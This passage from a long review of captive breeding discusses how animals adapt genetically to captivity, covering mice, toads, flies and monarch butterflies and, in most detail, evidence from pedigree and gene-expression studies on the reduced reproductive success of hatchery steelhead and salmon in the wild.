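The spread did widen in McPhee's oldfield mice. She tested how mice from families that had spent 0, 2, 14 and 35 generations in captivity reacted to a predator. The longer a line had been in captivity, the less likely its mice were to take cover and the more they differed from one another. Lacy and colleagues mention reports of the same widening in anti-predator behaviour. McPhee measured behaviour, not survival, so we don't know how many more of the 35th-generation mice an owl would have caught.

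Mallorcan midwife toads kept most of their defences for longer. In the first of two comparisons, Kraaijeveld-Smit, Griffiths and colleagues (2006), in *Captive breeding and the fitness of reintroduced species*, compared tadpoles from a natural population with tadpoles from a reintroduced population of the same ancestry. Conservationists had founded the reintroduced population with toads bred in captivity for three to eight generations. Both groups of tadpoles responded equally well to predators, even though the reintroduced population had been living without any.

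The second comparison was between two captive stocks, one kept for 1–2 generations and the other for 9–12. According to Conservation Evidence's *Captive breeding and the fitness of reintroduced species*, researchers exposed some tadpoles to chemical traces of viperine snakes and others to a control, and measured them every 15 days. Tadpoles from the longer-kept stock developed more slowly and had a shallower lower tail fin, but their tails were just as long. The fin was the only one of several defensive traits that had weakened. The two stocks had different ancestors, so the difference in the fin may predate captivity. Neither comparison measured how many tadpoles a snake would eat.

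Fruit flies have become less resistant to starvation in laboratory stocks, where food is plentiful. The evidence on heat tolerance is unsettled. *Parallel trait adaptation across opposing thermal environments in experimental Drosophila melanogaster populations* cites work on two species that found no change in how flies cope with heat shock.

### Monarchs that no longer fly south

The most closely studied loss of this kind is in monarch butterflies. Monarchs that develop in autumn in the United States and southern Canada stop maturing eggs and fly thousands of kilometres to winter in Mexico. Those that navigate badly die on the way, so every winter selects for good migrants. Commercial breeders, who sell monarchs to schools and for release at weddings, keep colonies going all year, which removes that selection.

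Tenger-Trolander, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Contemporary loss of migration in monarch butterflies*, bought monarchs from one breeder, caught wild ones, and raised the offspring of both outdoors in Chicago. Because both groups grew up in the same conditions, differences between them should be inherited. The researchers then tethered the offspring in a flight simulator that recorded their heading. In October, 25 butterflies of local descent flew south, scoring 0.65 on a scale from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (all flying steadily the same way). The 14 commercial butterflies scored 0.16, no better than chance.

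The commercial butterflies had kept some migratory traits. Their females still stopped maturing eggs in autumn, with the average falling from about 70 per female in August to 17 in October, much as it did in local females. But their wings were rounder, like those of monarch populations elsewhere that do not migrate. The researchers sequenced 15 butterflies from the commercial stock to check whether the breeder had started with non-migratory monarchs. The stock descended from North American migrants and showed no sign of mixing with non-migratory populations, so the changes probably happened in captivity.

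The "local" butterflies in the October test were a quarter commercial by descent, but they still flew south. Tenger-Trolander and colleagues take this to mean that one wild copy of the relevant genes is enough to keep the behaviour. That would fit Frankham's argument that the variants that spread in captivity tend to be recessive, but the support is weak because about half of all gene pairs in such a cross contain no commercial copy.

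The commercial stock had not entirely lost its sense of direction. *Maintenance and Loss of Migration and Migration-Associated Phenotypes in Monarch Butterflies* (Tenger-Trolander, 2020) found that when individuals were tested repeatedly, some flew south each time and others did not, as one would expect after relaxed selection. Other breeders' stocks may be in better condition. WRVO (2019) reported that several monarchs from a different breeder, released at a festival in San Antonio, had reached the wintering grounds in Mexico.

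Upbringing alone can produce the same failure. Wild monarchs that the researchers raised indoors under imitation autumn conditions did not fly south in the simulator either. Neither did monarchs that lived outdoors and were brought inside only to emerge from the chrysalis. *Captive-reared migratory monarch butterflies show natural orientation when released in the wild* (Wilcox, Newman and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result in the simulator, but when the team fitted captive-reared monarchs with radio transmitters and released them, the butterflies headed south. Davis (2021) objected in *Captive-reared migratory monarchs fly in the wrong direction*, partly because the experiment had no control group. Wilcox and colleagues defended their result in *Captive-reared monarchs tracked in the wild show southward migration*.

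This dispute doesn't undo the Chicago result, since both groups there grew up outdoors side by side, but a butterfly that scores poorly in a simulator might still migrate. An ability can be dormant because a cue is missing. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Changes and Genetic Mechanisms in Organisms Under Controlled Conditions*, describe a fungus whose output of the drug paclitaxel fell to less than a third of its original level after ten rounds of laboratory culture. Adding microbes from a host plant restored production completely, so the fungus had not lost the ability.

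### What flies and mice can show about larger animals

These experiments differ in what they can support, mainly because of what the researchers compared and where they tested it.

| Stock | Generations in captivity | Comparison | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway rats | 25 | Earlier generations of the colony | Breeding in captivity |
| Fruit flies (1992) | About 8 | Newly caught flies from the same place | Breeding in captivity |
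| Fruit flies (2003) | Up to 87 | Fitness at the start | Breeding in captivity |
| Fruit flies (2002) | 50 | Control flies | Breeding in captive and in wild-like conditions |
| White-footed mice | 18 | Earlier generations, and crosses between populations | Breeding in captivity |
| Large white butterflies | 100–150 | Recently wild butterflies reared alongside | Egg-laying in cages, body and wing shape |
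| Midwife toads | 3–8 and 9–12 | Natural population; stock kept for 1–2 generations | Tadpoles' response to predators |
| Oldfield mice | 2, 14 and 35 | Mice with no generations in captivity | Reaction to a predator |
| Monarchs | Long-term commercial stock | Wild-caught monarchs' offspring reared alongside | Heading in a simulator, egg development, wing shape |

The first difficulty in applying these results to zoos is that many zoo animals have much longer generations. Gilligan and Frankham's flies made half of their total gain in 15 generations, which takes less than two years at the pace of the 1992 experiment. The zoo antelope, with a generation of ten years, would need 150 years. If larger animals followed the same curve, most breeding programmes would end while adaptation was still in its fast early phase.

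Species that have few young probably would not follow this pattern so closely. Lacy and colleagues note that most reports of rapid reproductive adaptation concern species that produce very many young, such as flies and salmon, in which selection can be extremely strong. A female fly can lay hundreds of eggs, and in a stable population only two of her offspring need to survive. An elephant has a handful of calves in her life, so selection has far fewer offspring to act on.

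Selection can still be severe in mammals when some adults do not breed at all. Lacy and colleagues made 19 pairings of wild-caught mice, of which 12 reproduced, and used the ten most prolific pairs as founders. Almost half the pairings left no descendants in the experiment, before the first captive generation had begun. A zoo that starts with wild-caught animals, many of which refuse to breed, faces the same selection even if the species has few young.

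The small fly populations are also a better guide to a typical zoo population than the large ones. Fourteen of Woodworth's 23 populations had an N<sub>e</sub> of 50 or less. All fourteen lost most of their fitness under wild-like conditions, but inbreeding was probably a larger part of the cause in these populations than in the large ones. We can't learn anything from flies about skills that young animals learn from their parents, because flies don't teach their young.

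## How well do hatchery salmon and trout reproduce in the wild?

Hatchery salmon and trout provide the best evidence on how captive-bred animals reproduce in the wild, which the laboratory experiments on flies and mice did not measure. Hatcheries release the young into rivers, and the survivors come back as adults to breed. On a few rivers, a dam or weir sends nearly all returning adults through a trap, so researchers can take DNA from almost every potential parent and later work out whose offspring returned.

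### Steelhead and hatcheries

Much of the work concerns steelhead, the sea-going form of rainbow trout. Steelhead hatch in river gravel and usually spend one to three years in fresh water. They then become smolts, turning silver as their bodies adjust to salt water. They feed in the ocean, typically for a year or two, and return to spawn in the river where they hatched. Other rainbow trout never leave the river, and the two forms interbreed.

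Hatchery staff catch adult fish, mix their eggs and milt by hand, and raise the young away from predators with plenty of food. They usually release steelhead as one-year-old smolts, a year younger than most wild steelhead are when they leave the river. Captivity therefore covers mate choice, the egg and the first year of life. After release, the surviving fish live in the same river and ocean as wild fish, where natural selection acts on them.

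Early release may matter. *Age at release affects developmental physiology and sex-specific phenotypic diversity* (2025) reports that hatchery steelhead released at age two had slightly higher overall survival until they returned to the spawning streams than those released at age one.

Traditional hatcheries produce fish for people to catch. They often breed their own returning fish for many generations, and some started with fish from another river. Supplementation hatcheries try to rebuild a wild population by breeding fish from the local river and releasing the offspring to spawn there.

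Hatcheries release more than five billion salmon into the North Pacific each year, according to Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014) in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*. *Phenotypic Sorting of Pink Salmon Hatchery Strays May Alleviate Adverse Impacts* (2025) reports that the world's largest pink salmon programme alone, in Alaska's Prince William Sound, releases 600 to 700 million young fish a year.

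Most of these researchers call any fish born in a river "wild", even if both its parents came from a hatchery. "Natural-origin" is less misleading, because in some rivers many river-born fish have recent hatchery ancestors.

### Counting offspring on the Hood River

The most influential study took place on the Hood River in Oregon, where every steelhead had to pass the Powerdale Dam to reach its spawning grounds. From 1991, state biologists emptied a trap in the dam every day and took scales or a fin clip from each fish before letting it continue upstream. They recognised hatchery fish by a missing fin, which the hatchery had cut off before release. Araki (2008), in *Hatchery Stocking for Restoring Wild Populations*, describes how he and his colleagues used more than 15,000 of these samples to build a family tree.

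They examined eight markers, which are stretches of DNA where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies greatly between fish, and each fish inherits one version of each marker from its mother and one from its father. If a female has versions with 12 and 17 repeats at one marker, all her offspring must have a 12 or a 17, so a fish with 14 and 21 cannot be hers. One marker rules out only some unrelated fish, but the eight together ruled out more than 99.96 per cent of them.

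Growth rings on the scales show a fish's age. If a fish returned in 2000 at the age of four, its parents were among those that went over the dam in 1996, so the researchers only needed to compare it with those fish. They did this for each returning fish born in the river and counted how many returning offspring each parent had. A parent with no matches scored zero. The count runs from adult to adult, so it includes survival at sea.

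They then divided the average for hatchery fish by the average for natural-origin fish that spawned in the same year. This ratio is the relative reproductive success, and a value of 1 means the two groups did equally well. Using the same year matters because river and ocean conditions vary from year to year. In the winter-run population, which spawns separately from the summer run, the 1995 spawners produced an average of 2.68 returning offspring each, while the 2000 spawners produced 0.28.

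Rainbow trout that stayed in the river never entered the trap, and the samples lacked about 30 per cent of the parents of returning steelhead, mostly fathers. This biases the comparison only if hatchery and natural-origin steelhead differ in how often their young stay in the river. The method also produces false matches when there are a thousand or more candidate parents. These fall on both groups roughly at random, which makes the groups look more alike than they are, so researchers estimate the error rate and correct for it.

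The traditional hatchery stocks came from other rivers and had spent about ten generations in a hatchery. In the Hood River, these fish left only 8 per cent as many returning offspring as natural-origin fish in the winter run, and 33 per cent in the summer run. Their generations in captivity may explain this, but fish from other rivers may also have been poorly suited to the Hood River from the start.

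The supplementation fish, whose parents were local natural-origin fish, did much better, at 85 per cent. That figure is corrected for anglers, who could take hatchery fish above the dam in some years. Without the correction it is 74 per cent. Christie and his co-authors think the true value lies between the two.

### One hatchery parent or none

A year in tanks could make any fish a worse breeder in a river, so a reproductive success of 85 per cent does not show that the fish had changed genetically.

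The next generation allowed a better comparison. When the first supplementation fish returned, the hatchery's managers crossed some of them with natural-origin fish, and they also continued to cross natural-origin fish with each other. The young fish therefore had either one hatchery-born parent or none. They all had local ancestry, and the hatchery raised them together and released them into the same river. If the year in the tanks were the whole problem, both groups should have bred equally well.

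Hatchery fish with one hatchery-born parent left only 55 per cent as many returning offspring as hatchery fish with two wild-born parents. Their reproductive success was 38 per cent of that of natural-origin fish. Since both groups of hatchery fish were raised the same way, the difference between them must have come through the parents, even though one group had only one more generation of hatchery ancestry, on one parent's side. This is strong evidence that the disadvantage was inherited, though some of the inheritance could be epigenetic.

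Araki, Cooper and Blouin published these results in *Science* in 2007 and estimated that reproductive success falls by about 40 per cent per captive-reared generation. They combined the Hood River figures with four estimates from other local hatchery stocks (two of steelhead, one of Atlantic salmon and one of brown trout) and fitted a declining curve. Araki describes the result as a loss of 37.5 per cent per generation, but the formula he gives for the curve is e<sup>−0.375t</sup>, where t is the number of generations, which gives a loss of about 31 per cent. He also gives a range of 30 to 40 per cent, which is a fairer summary of a curve based on so few points from several species.

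Even a 31 per cent loss is hundreds of times the first-generation loss in Ford's model of selection on one trait. Araki argues that selection on several traits at once, or very strong selection on one, could cause such a loss, but that harmful mutations build up too slowly to do so.

A supplementation programme therefore loses much of its value if it keeps breeding from its own fish. Araki gives the example of adding 100 hatchery fish to a population of 100 wild fish, well below the number the river could support. If the hatchery fish reproduced as well as the wild ones, the next generation would number 200. If their reproductive success fell by 37.5 per cent with each generation in captivity, the next generation would number 163 with hatchery fish from one generation of captive breeding, 139 after two, 110 after five and 101 after ten.

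### Success in the hatchery, failure in the river

If the hatchery fish were adapting to captivity, they should also have become better at breeding there. Christie, Blouin and others tested this in 2012, using Hood River pedigrees covering 12,700 fish. Among fish bred in the same hatchery, first-generation hatchery fish produced nearly twice as many returning adult offspring as natural-origin fish, a gain that took Frankham and Loebel's fruit flies about eight generations.

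This result alone is open to the same objection as before, because the hatchery-born parents were raised differently from the others. So the researchers also compared the natural-origin broodstock with each other. Some of these parents had many returning offspring and others had few. If the first group were generally vigorous, their offspring should also have bred well in the river.

Hatchery fish with five or more returning siblings averaged 0.62 returning offspring when they spawned in the river, compared with 2.05 for the rest. The fish from smaller families therefore roughly replaced themselves, while those from large families fell far short of doing so.

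Suppose ten pairs supply a hatchery's eggs. Nine pairs have two returning offspring each and the tenth has twelve, so the tenth pair's offspring make up 40 per cent of the 30 returning fish. With the averages above, the 30 fish would leave about 1.5 returning offspring each. If each pair had had three returning offspring, and the tenth pair's were still the poor breeders, the average would have been about 1.9. The unequal family sizes would have reduced the group's reproductive success in the river by more than a fifth.

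Each broodstock fish's success was measured by how many of its offspring returned as adults, so the large families had also survived in the ocean. Whatever trait made them successful must have helped in the hatchery or after release as smolts, then done harm at spawning or in the next generation. Larger size at release might be such a trait, if fish that grow fast in a hatchery do worse in a river, but the pedigrees do not show which trait was responsible.

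Ford and others found a similar trade-off in Chinook salmon on the Wenatchee River in Washington State, though only in males. Pairs that did well in the hatchery produced many sons, and those sons tended to come back younger and smaller and to breed poorly. This suggests one way the trade-off could arise, because small males often lose out to large ones when competing for females.

### Six programmes compared

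In a 2014 review, Christie, Ford and Blouin collected 51 estimates from six studies of four species to see whether the Hood River was unusual. All the studies covered programmes that used local broodstock. On average, hatchery fish had about half the reproductive success of natural-origin fish.

| River and fish | Natural-origin share of broodstock | Relative reproductive success |
|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee, Washington: Chinook salmon | 30% | 0.45 |
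| Umpqua, Oregon: coho salmon | 50% | 0.64 |
| Hood River, Oregon: steelhead | 100% | 0.74 |
| Malbaie, Quebec: Atlantic salmon | All or nearly all | 0.49 |
| Little Sheep Creek, Oregon: steelhead | 10% | 0.38 |
| Johnson Creek, Idaho: Chinook salmon | 98% | 0.63 |

Programmes that took in more natural-origin fish tended to do better, with the Malbaie as the clear exception. The comparison is rough because the rivers and species differ, and some studies counted juvenile offspring while others counted adults. At Little Sheep Creek, many of the "wild" fish probably had hatchery ancestors. If those ancestors passed on any disadvantage, the figure of 0.38 would understate the gap between hatchery fish and a truly wild population.

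The Malbaie programme took its broodstock straight from the river, yet its hatchery fish had only about half the reproductive success of natural-origin fish (Milot et al., 2013). Part of the reason was that more of the hatchery fish returned after a single winter at sea, and such fish have fewer offspring than those that stay longer. Hatchery fish released as fry did better than those released as smolts, but they too were less successful than natural-origin fish.

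The Umpqua coho showed a similar pattern. Some of those fish left the hatchery before they had begun to feed, so they had almost no experience of hatchery life beyond the egg. The females' reproductive success was 84 per cent of that of natural-origin fish, and the males' was 62 per cent. Only the males' shortfall was statistically clear. Across the six programmes, hatchery males did worse than hatchery females in 15 of 21 comparisons, each relative to natural-origin fish of the same sex. Males may suffer more because they must compete for mates in a river, whereas hatchery staff can breed from any male. Early maturity in hatchery males is another possible reason.

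The genetic evidence from these programmes was much less consistent than the evidence that hatchery fish breed poorly. The Umpqua and Wenatchee salmon studies both repeated the comparison between hatchery fish with more and with less hatchery ancestry, and neither found a significant difference. Some of the shortfall in Wenatchee Chinook arose because hatchery fish tended to spawn lower down the river, where all fish bred less successfully.

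A non-significant difference between hatchery and natural-origin fish can be weak evidence that they reproduce equally well, because most spawning salmon leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many. Christie and his co-authors simulated populations with this pattern. If hatchery fish had 80 per cent of the success of natural-origin fish, a year with 50 returning parents would usually give an estimate between 50 and 130 per cent. Even samples of more than 400 fish had little chance of detecting a true shortfall of 10 per cent. Half of the review's estimates came from fewer than 250 fish.

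Small samples are still a problem in programmes for endangered populations. *Multidisciplinary Evaluation of a 10‐Year Restoration Program for Two Endangered Atlantic Salmon* (2026) describes a parentage test in which the possible parents were 11 adults that returned in 2021 and 35 that returned in 2022. With so few fish, researchers can show that a stocked fish has bred, but they cannot measure a moderate loss of reproductive success.

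### The case for supplementation at Johnson Creek

The most favourable of the six studies comes from Johnson Creek in Idaho, where the Nez Perce Tribe began breeding Chinook salmon in 1998 to keep the population from dying out. The programme meant to breed only natural-origin fish, and it used just seven hatchery fish, by mistake. The creek also had almost no history of hatchery releases. Hess, Rabe and colleagues (2012) followed the fish for two generations in *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness*.

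Fish that the tribe took into the hatchery produced on average 4.7 times as many adult offspring as fish left to spawn in the creek, ranging from 1.2 to 8 times depending on the year. For the two broodstock years that the researchers could follow for another generation, the fish taken into the hatchery also had 1.3 times as many adult grandchildren.

Hess and colleagues found no significant difference in reproductive success between hatchery and natural-origin fish that bred successfully. The relative success of hatchery fish was 1.11 for females and 0.89 for males. These averages exclude fish with no returning offspring, which is a serious omission because most of the fish leave none. When the researchers included all the fish, relative success was 1.00 for females but only 0.64 for males, a significant shortfall. About 31 per cent of hatchery males had at least one returning offspring,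 compared with 40 per cent of natural-origin males.

Hess and colleagues reply that males without offspring cannot affect the fitness of the wild population, since they pass on no genes. This is partly right, but a male whose young all died before adulthood also counts as having no offspring, and he may have fertilised eggs that a better father could have fertilised. Hatchery males were clearly worse at breeding in the creek, and the comparison doesn't settle the main question of whether the reasons were genetic.

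For the 1998 broodstock, the hatchery's advantage was 2.8-fold in adult offspring but only 1.4-fold in grandchildren, so the hatchery-born fish seem to have left about half as many offspring each as the natural-origin fish. For the 2000 broodstock, the advantage was about 1.2-fold in offspring and 1.3-fold in grandchildren, with no sign that the hatchery-born fish reproduced less well. Two years are too few to tell which result is typical.

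The researchers also compared mating pairs in the creek. Pairs of one hatchery and one natural-origin fish were 107 per cent as successful as natural-origin pairs, and pairs of two hatchery fish were 94 per cent as successful. Neither difference was significant. These comparisons also miss pairs that left no offspring, because a DNA test can identify a pair only through its offspring.

Hess and colleagues report that their statistical power was also limited. Among the fish that bred successfully, a loss usually had to be at least 12 to 22 per cent for a single year's comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For matings between two hatchery fish in 2003, the researchers had just four offspring. Females' success in those matings would have had to fall to 43 per cent of normal for the test to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Johnson Creek is good evidence that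 the hatchery produced more fish and that any genetic harm in the first generations was not dramatic, but it is weak evidence that there was no harm.

Other programmes have also added many fish. A sockeye salmon programme on Auke Lake in Alaska had 6 to 49 times the productivity of natural spawning in the three years evaluated, according to *Advances in salmonid genetics* (2024). Such figures do not measure how well the hatchery fish later bred, and a programme can greatly increase numbers while breeding ability declines.

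*Genetic monitoring of a long-term, large-scale experimental steelhead supplementation program* (2025) reports on a different approach, in which managers keep steelhead in captivity until they mature and then release them to spawn. In three rivers, the released adults produced on average 31, 19 and 14 per cent of the juveniles that researchers sampled. These shares were highest when managers released the most fish, so we can't infer much from them about how well each fish reproduced. In one river, the 2007 captive group had the genetic diversity expected from only about three breeding adults, compared with about 48 for the natural group.

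### Broodstock history on the Wenatchee

Later work on Wenatchee steelhead is the closest test of the Hood River result. In *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*, Ford, Murdoch and colleagues (2016) sampled 6,200 adults that spawned between 2008 and 2011 and 5,497 of the juveniles born in those years. The hatchery had made three kinds of cross, so the researchers could compare hatchery fish with two, one or no hatchery-born parents. They counted juveniles rather than returning adults, so the results leave out survival at sea.

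| Hatchery-born parents | Females, relative to natural-origin females | Males, relative to natural-origin males |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.09–0.17 | 0.12–0.17 |
| One | 0.46–0.54 | 0.24–0.41 |
| None | 0.80–1.70 | 0.26–0.93 |

The ranges cover the years with enough fish to compare. Hatchery females with no hatchery-born parents reproduced as well as natural-origin females in three of the four years, and significantly better in 2010. Hatchery males with the same parentage usually reproduced less well than natural-origin males. Fish with two hatchery-born parents reproduced about as poorly as the traditional stock on the Hood River.

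These data also allow a direct comparison with the Hood River figure of 55 per cent. Among females, fish with one hatchery-born parent had 58, 55 and 29 per cent as many juveniles as fish with none in 2008, 2009 and 2010. Among males, the figures were 90, 71 and 44 per cent. The geometric mean of the six figures is about 55 per cent. The match must be partly luck, given how much the years differ, but both rivers show a large effect in the same direction.

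The Wenatchee comparison was less well controlled than the Hood River one. Fish with no hatchery-born parents began life at a different hatchery from the others, and staff released them mostly into Nason Creek, a tributary where steelhead often bred more successfully. Ford and colleagues accounted for spawning location and still found a clear effect of parentage. They concluded that genes mattered but could not rule out some effect of upbringing.

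A larger complication is that until 1998, the hatchery fish released into the Wenatchee came from broodstock caught at dams on the Columbia River, and some of their ancestors belonged to other populations. Some of the hatchery-born parents in the study may still have carried genes from that older stock. Their offspring may have done poorly because of decades of hatchery breeding or because of ancestry from other populations, so the study doesn't show that one extra generation in a hatchery was enough to cause the decline.

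It is unclear why ancestry mattered so much in steelhead on both rivers but had no detectable effect in Umpqua coho or Wenatchee Chinook. Low statistical power may explain part of the difference. The coho and Chinook studies may also have compared groups with more similar ancestry. If many natural-origin broodstock fish had hatchery grandparents, the offspring of two such fish would not differ much from the offspring of hatchery-born fish.

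Steelhead hatcheries may also select more strongly. Hess and colleagues point out that hatcheries typically push steelhead to become smolts within a year, although in nature they take two years or more. Fish that grow too slowly for this schedule would be at a disadvantage, and they could make up a large part of each brood. Comparisons of young fish that grew up together also suggest an inherited change. *A single generation of domestication heritably alters the expression* (2016) reports that crosses of Hood River steelhead differed in the activity of hundreds of genes after one generation in a hatchery.

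## Is the change in hatchery fish genetic, and which traits are selected?

A hatchery fish can breed poorly in a river for reasons that its young do not inherit, such as the effects of a year in a tank. Those effects end with the fish, but inherited harm spreads into the wild population when the fish mates. Biologists consider five explanations for the poor breeding, and more than one may be true.

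The simplest explanation is that hatchery conditions leave the fish itself poorly prepared for the wild. *Early rearing environment impacts cerebellar growth in juvenile salmon* reports that newly hatched steelhead grew a larger cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, in a standard rearing tank with stones added than genetically similar fish did in conventional tanks.

A maternal effect is any influence a mother has on her young apart from the genes she passes on, usually through the size or contents of her eggs. A female that grew up on hatchery pellets may lay different eggs from a river-reared female with the same genes. Inbreeding could also play a part, because a hatchery raises many siblings from a few adults, and those siblings return together and may mate with each other. Hatchery life might also alter a fish's epigenetic marks, which can raise or lower the activity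 of its genes, and the fish might pass some of those marks on. The last explanation is selection.

### What a crossing experiment can separate

Researchers can test most of these explanations by mating one hatchery female and one natural-origin female with each of two males, one hatchery and one natural-origin. The four resulting families have two hatchery parents, only a hatchery mother, only a hatchery father, or no hatchery parent. If all the young grow up in identical conditions, the explanations predict different results.

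| Explanation | Two hatchery parents compared with none | Hatchery mother only compared with hatchery father only |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of rearing that end with the parent | No difference | No difference |
| Maternal effects | Difference | Equally large difference |
| Inbreeding | Difference, if the hatchery parents are relatives | No difference; both resemble families with no hatchery parent |
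| Epigenetic marks passed on by both parents | Difference | No difference; both fall between the other two groups |
| Selection on many genes of small effect | Difference | No difference; both fall between the other two groups |

The predictions in the last two rows are the same, so this design cannot tell inherited marks from changes in gene frequencies.

The Hood River pedigrees had already weakened two of the explanations, inbreeding and the fish's own upbringing. Hatchery fish with one hatchery-born parent did much worse than those with none. Their other parent was of natural origin, so few of these couples can have been close relatives, and inbreeding is an unlikely cause of the gap. Christie and colleagues also describe a later comparison of river-born fish, in which those with two hatchery-born parents had only 37 per cent of the reproductive success of those with two wild-born parents.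 These fish had spent their whole lives in the wild, so their own upbringing cannot explain the difference, though their mothers' upbringing still could.

### Matos's objection

A 2012 study found that first-generation hatchery steelhead produced nearly twice as many returning offspring in the hatchery as natural-origin fish did. The main objection was that some of this gain might come from maternal effects rather than evolution, as Matos (2012) argued in *Maternal Effects Can Inflate Rate of Adaptation to Captivity*. Hatchery mothers had spent their first year in the hatchery, which could have changed their eggs in ways that helped their offspring there.

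In the original data, the natural-origin mothers with the largest hatchery families had the offspring that did worst in the river. These mothers had not grown up in a hatchery, so hatchery rearing of the mother cannot have produced that trade-off. But the trade-off doesn't show how much of the twofold gain came from maternal effects. A maternal effect can also be heritable, for example if some females inherit a tendency to lay large eggs.

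Christie's group then tested for maternal effects directly in the 2016 paper *A single generation of domestication heritably alters the expression*. They crossed Hood River steelhead, raised the young together in the hatchery and measured how active their genes were by the number of RNA copies the cells had made of each gene.

The offspring of two hatchery parents and the offspring of two wild parents differed in the activity of 723 genes. The comparison used 70 fish from 24 families. Because siblings are not independent evidence, the researchers repeated it with only one fish per family and still found an average of 579 differing genes. They then used five of the two-by-two sets to compare fish that had only a hatchery mother with fish that had only a hatchery father. These differed at an average of 51 genes, while fish from the same sets with two hatchery parents differed from those with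 two wild parents at 477. If the mother's upbringing had been responsible, the two numbers should have been about the same.

### The Siletz River experiment

Christie, Blouin and two others repeated the experiment with steelhead from another Oregon river, the Siletz, in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (2026). It went as follows:

1. The team collected adults returning from the sea. The hatchery fish among them had natural-origin parents and had spent only their first year in a hatchery.
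2. They made 15 two-by-two sets of crosses, which gave 60 families. Each adult took part in only one set.
3. They incubated the eggs and raised the young under the same controlled conditions until the fry had absorbed their yolk. They then froze all the fry on the same day, within about an hour of the same time, because gene activity changes with age and time of day.
4. They measured gene activity in one male and one female from each family, 120 fish in all.
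5. They compared the 30 fry that had two hatchery parents with the 30 that had none, and then compared the two kinds of mixed family.

The activity of 385 genes differed between fry with two hatchery parents and fry with none, but only 5 genes differed between fry with only a hatchery mother and fry with only a hatchery father. In both of these mixed groups, the activity of the 385 genes was about halfway between that of the other two groups. This is the result expected from selection or from epigenetic marks passed on by both parents, and it is hard to reconcile with a maternal effect. The fry with two hatchery parents were also no more closely related to one another than the fry with none.

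At the team's threshold, about 5 per cent of the 385 genes, or roughly 19, should be false positives. A second statistical method, which accounted for the siblings, found 336 differing genes, all among the 385.

The count of 385 differing genes is weaker evidence than it looks. To see how often chance would produce such a result, the researchers pooled the 60 fry from the two unmixed groups, divided them at random into two groups of 30 and counted the differing genes, repeating this 1,000 times. Nearly 5 per cent of the random divisions produced at least 385 differing genes. The 385 genes are far from independent evidence because many genes rise and fall in activity together, so a few unusual fry in one group can shift hundreds of genes at once.

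The researchers call this test conservative. The probability was lower, about 2 per cent, for the 290 genes that were more active in the fry with two hatchery parents. It was 15 per cent for the 95 genes that were less active, which is no evidence of a real difference. The similar result from the Hood River makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but Christie and Blouin led both experiments, and no other laboratory has yet repeated them.

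The researchers also didn't know when the parents had entered the Siletz. If hatchery and natural-origin adults returned at different times, the two groups might differ genetically because of which fish staff chose as broodstock rather than what happened in the tanks. The team thinks this is unlikely, because the two kinds of fish return at overlapping times on the Siletz and run timing made no difference to the Hood River genes.

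The experiment measured gene activity only in fry that had just finished their yolk, not in smolts or spawning adults. It also did not test whether any of the 385 differences helps a fish in a hatchery or harms it in a river.

### Chemical marks or changed genes?

Hatchery rearing changes DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. Le Luyer and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Epigenetic Modifications Induced by Hatchery Rearing in a Pacific Salmon*, compared hatchery-reared and wild coho from two distant rivers. They found similar methylation changes in the hatchery fish of both rivers, although hatchery and wild fish within each river did not differ genetically. *Temporal Dynamics of DNA Methylation Patterns in Response to Rearing Juvenile Steelhead* describes an earlier study of adult steelhead in which methylation differed between hatchery- and natural-origin fish,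 but DNA sequence variation could not distinguish them.

These fish had grown up in different places, however, so the comparisons show that hatchery rearing alters a fish's methylation marks, which is plasticity, but not that fish pass those marks to their offspring. The link between methylation and gene activity is also uncertain. Leitwein and colleagues (2022) found strong, parallel differences in gene activity between hatchery and wild adult coho, but these were only weakly associated with methylation.

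The Siletz researchers think inherited marks are unlikely to explain all of their result. Epigenetic effects that last one generation usually arise when conditions act on a mother and the young inside her at the same time, and this would have looked like a maternal effect in the crosses. Longer-lasting marks seem to be rarer, but the researchers do not rule them out. One reason for caution is that three-quarters of the 385 genes were more active in the fry with two hatchery parents. Animals exposed to heat or cold often show a similar pattern, so the team suggests that hatchery life might set off a stress response that carries over into the next generation.

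The mechanism affects how long the harm lasts. Epigenetic marks might fade after a generation or two in the river. If gene variants have changed in frequency, natural selection has to reverse the change, and in the strong-selection version of Ford's model, getting halfway back took about 30 generations.

The crosses in the 2016 study support the idea that the differences between hatchery and wild fish are inherited, but the experiment measured RNA. Oregon State University's press release nevertheless described changes "at the DNA level" and said the findings "essentially close the case" on whether hatchery and wild fish can differ genetically. The young of hatchery parents and those of wild parents hardly differed in DNA sequence. The difference was 0.009 on a scale from 0 (identical gene frequencies) to 1 (completely different ones), the same as between the two kinds of family with one hatchery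 and one wild parent.

The 2016 paper uses this figure as evidence against drift, which should have altered the whole genome. The argument is reasonable, but inherited marks would also be expected to produce this figure. Selection could also produce it if it slightly shifted the frequencies of many variants or acted on a few genes that control others.

Whole-genome scans look for changes in the DNA itself, and they work better after more generations have passed. In *Genomic Evidence for Domestication Selection in Three Hatchery Populations of Chinook Salmon*, Howe and colleagues (2024) compared three Alaskan hatchery stocks with the wild populations they came from about seven generations earlier. They found 14 short stretches of DNA where a hatchery stock differed from its wild source far more than in the rest of the genome. This is good evidence of genetic change.

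None of the 14 stretches appeared in more than one stock. A change shared by all three would be very hard to attribute to chance. Because there was no such overlap, drift could explain some of the 14, though the three stocks may also have adapted through different genes. The gene-activity studies also overlap little. The Siletz team compared its list with those of five other studies and found only five genes in common, though the comparison was rough because many of the studies did not publish full lists.

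### Fast growth before release

Larger smolts are more likely to survive at sea, so the early release of hatchery steelhead should favour fish that grow quickly in a crowded tank. Traits that help them grow quickly there, such as boldness at feeding time or a metabolism suited to rich food, might be harmful in a stream with predators and little to eat.

Blouin, Wrey and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster*, tested this idea with fish from the Wilson River in Oregon. They bred 20 families from pairs of hatchery fish and 20 from pairs of wild fish. They put some of the young from nearly every family in hatchery tanks and others in two artificial streams, 55 metres long, with pools, riffles and natural insect prey. The streams had no large predators in the water, though kingfishers sometimes got in under the netting.

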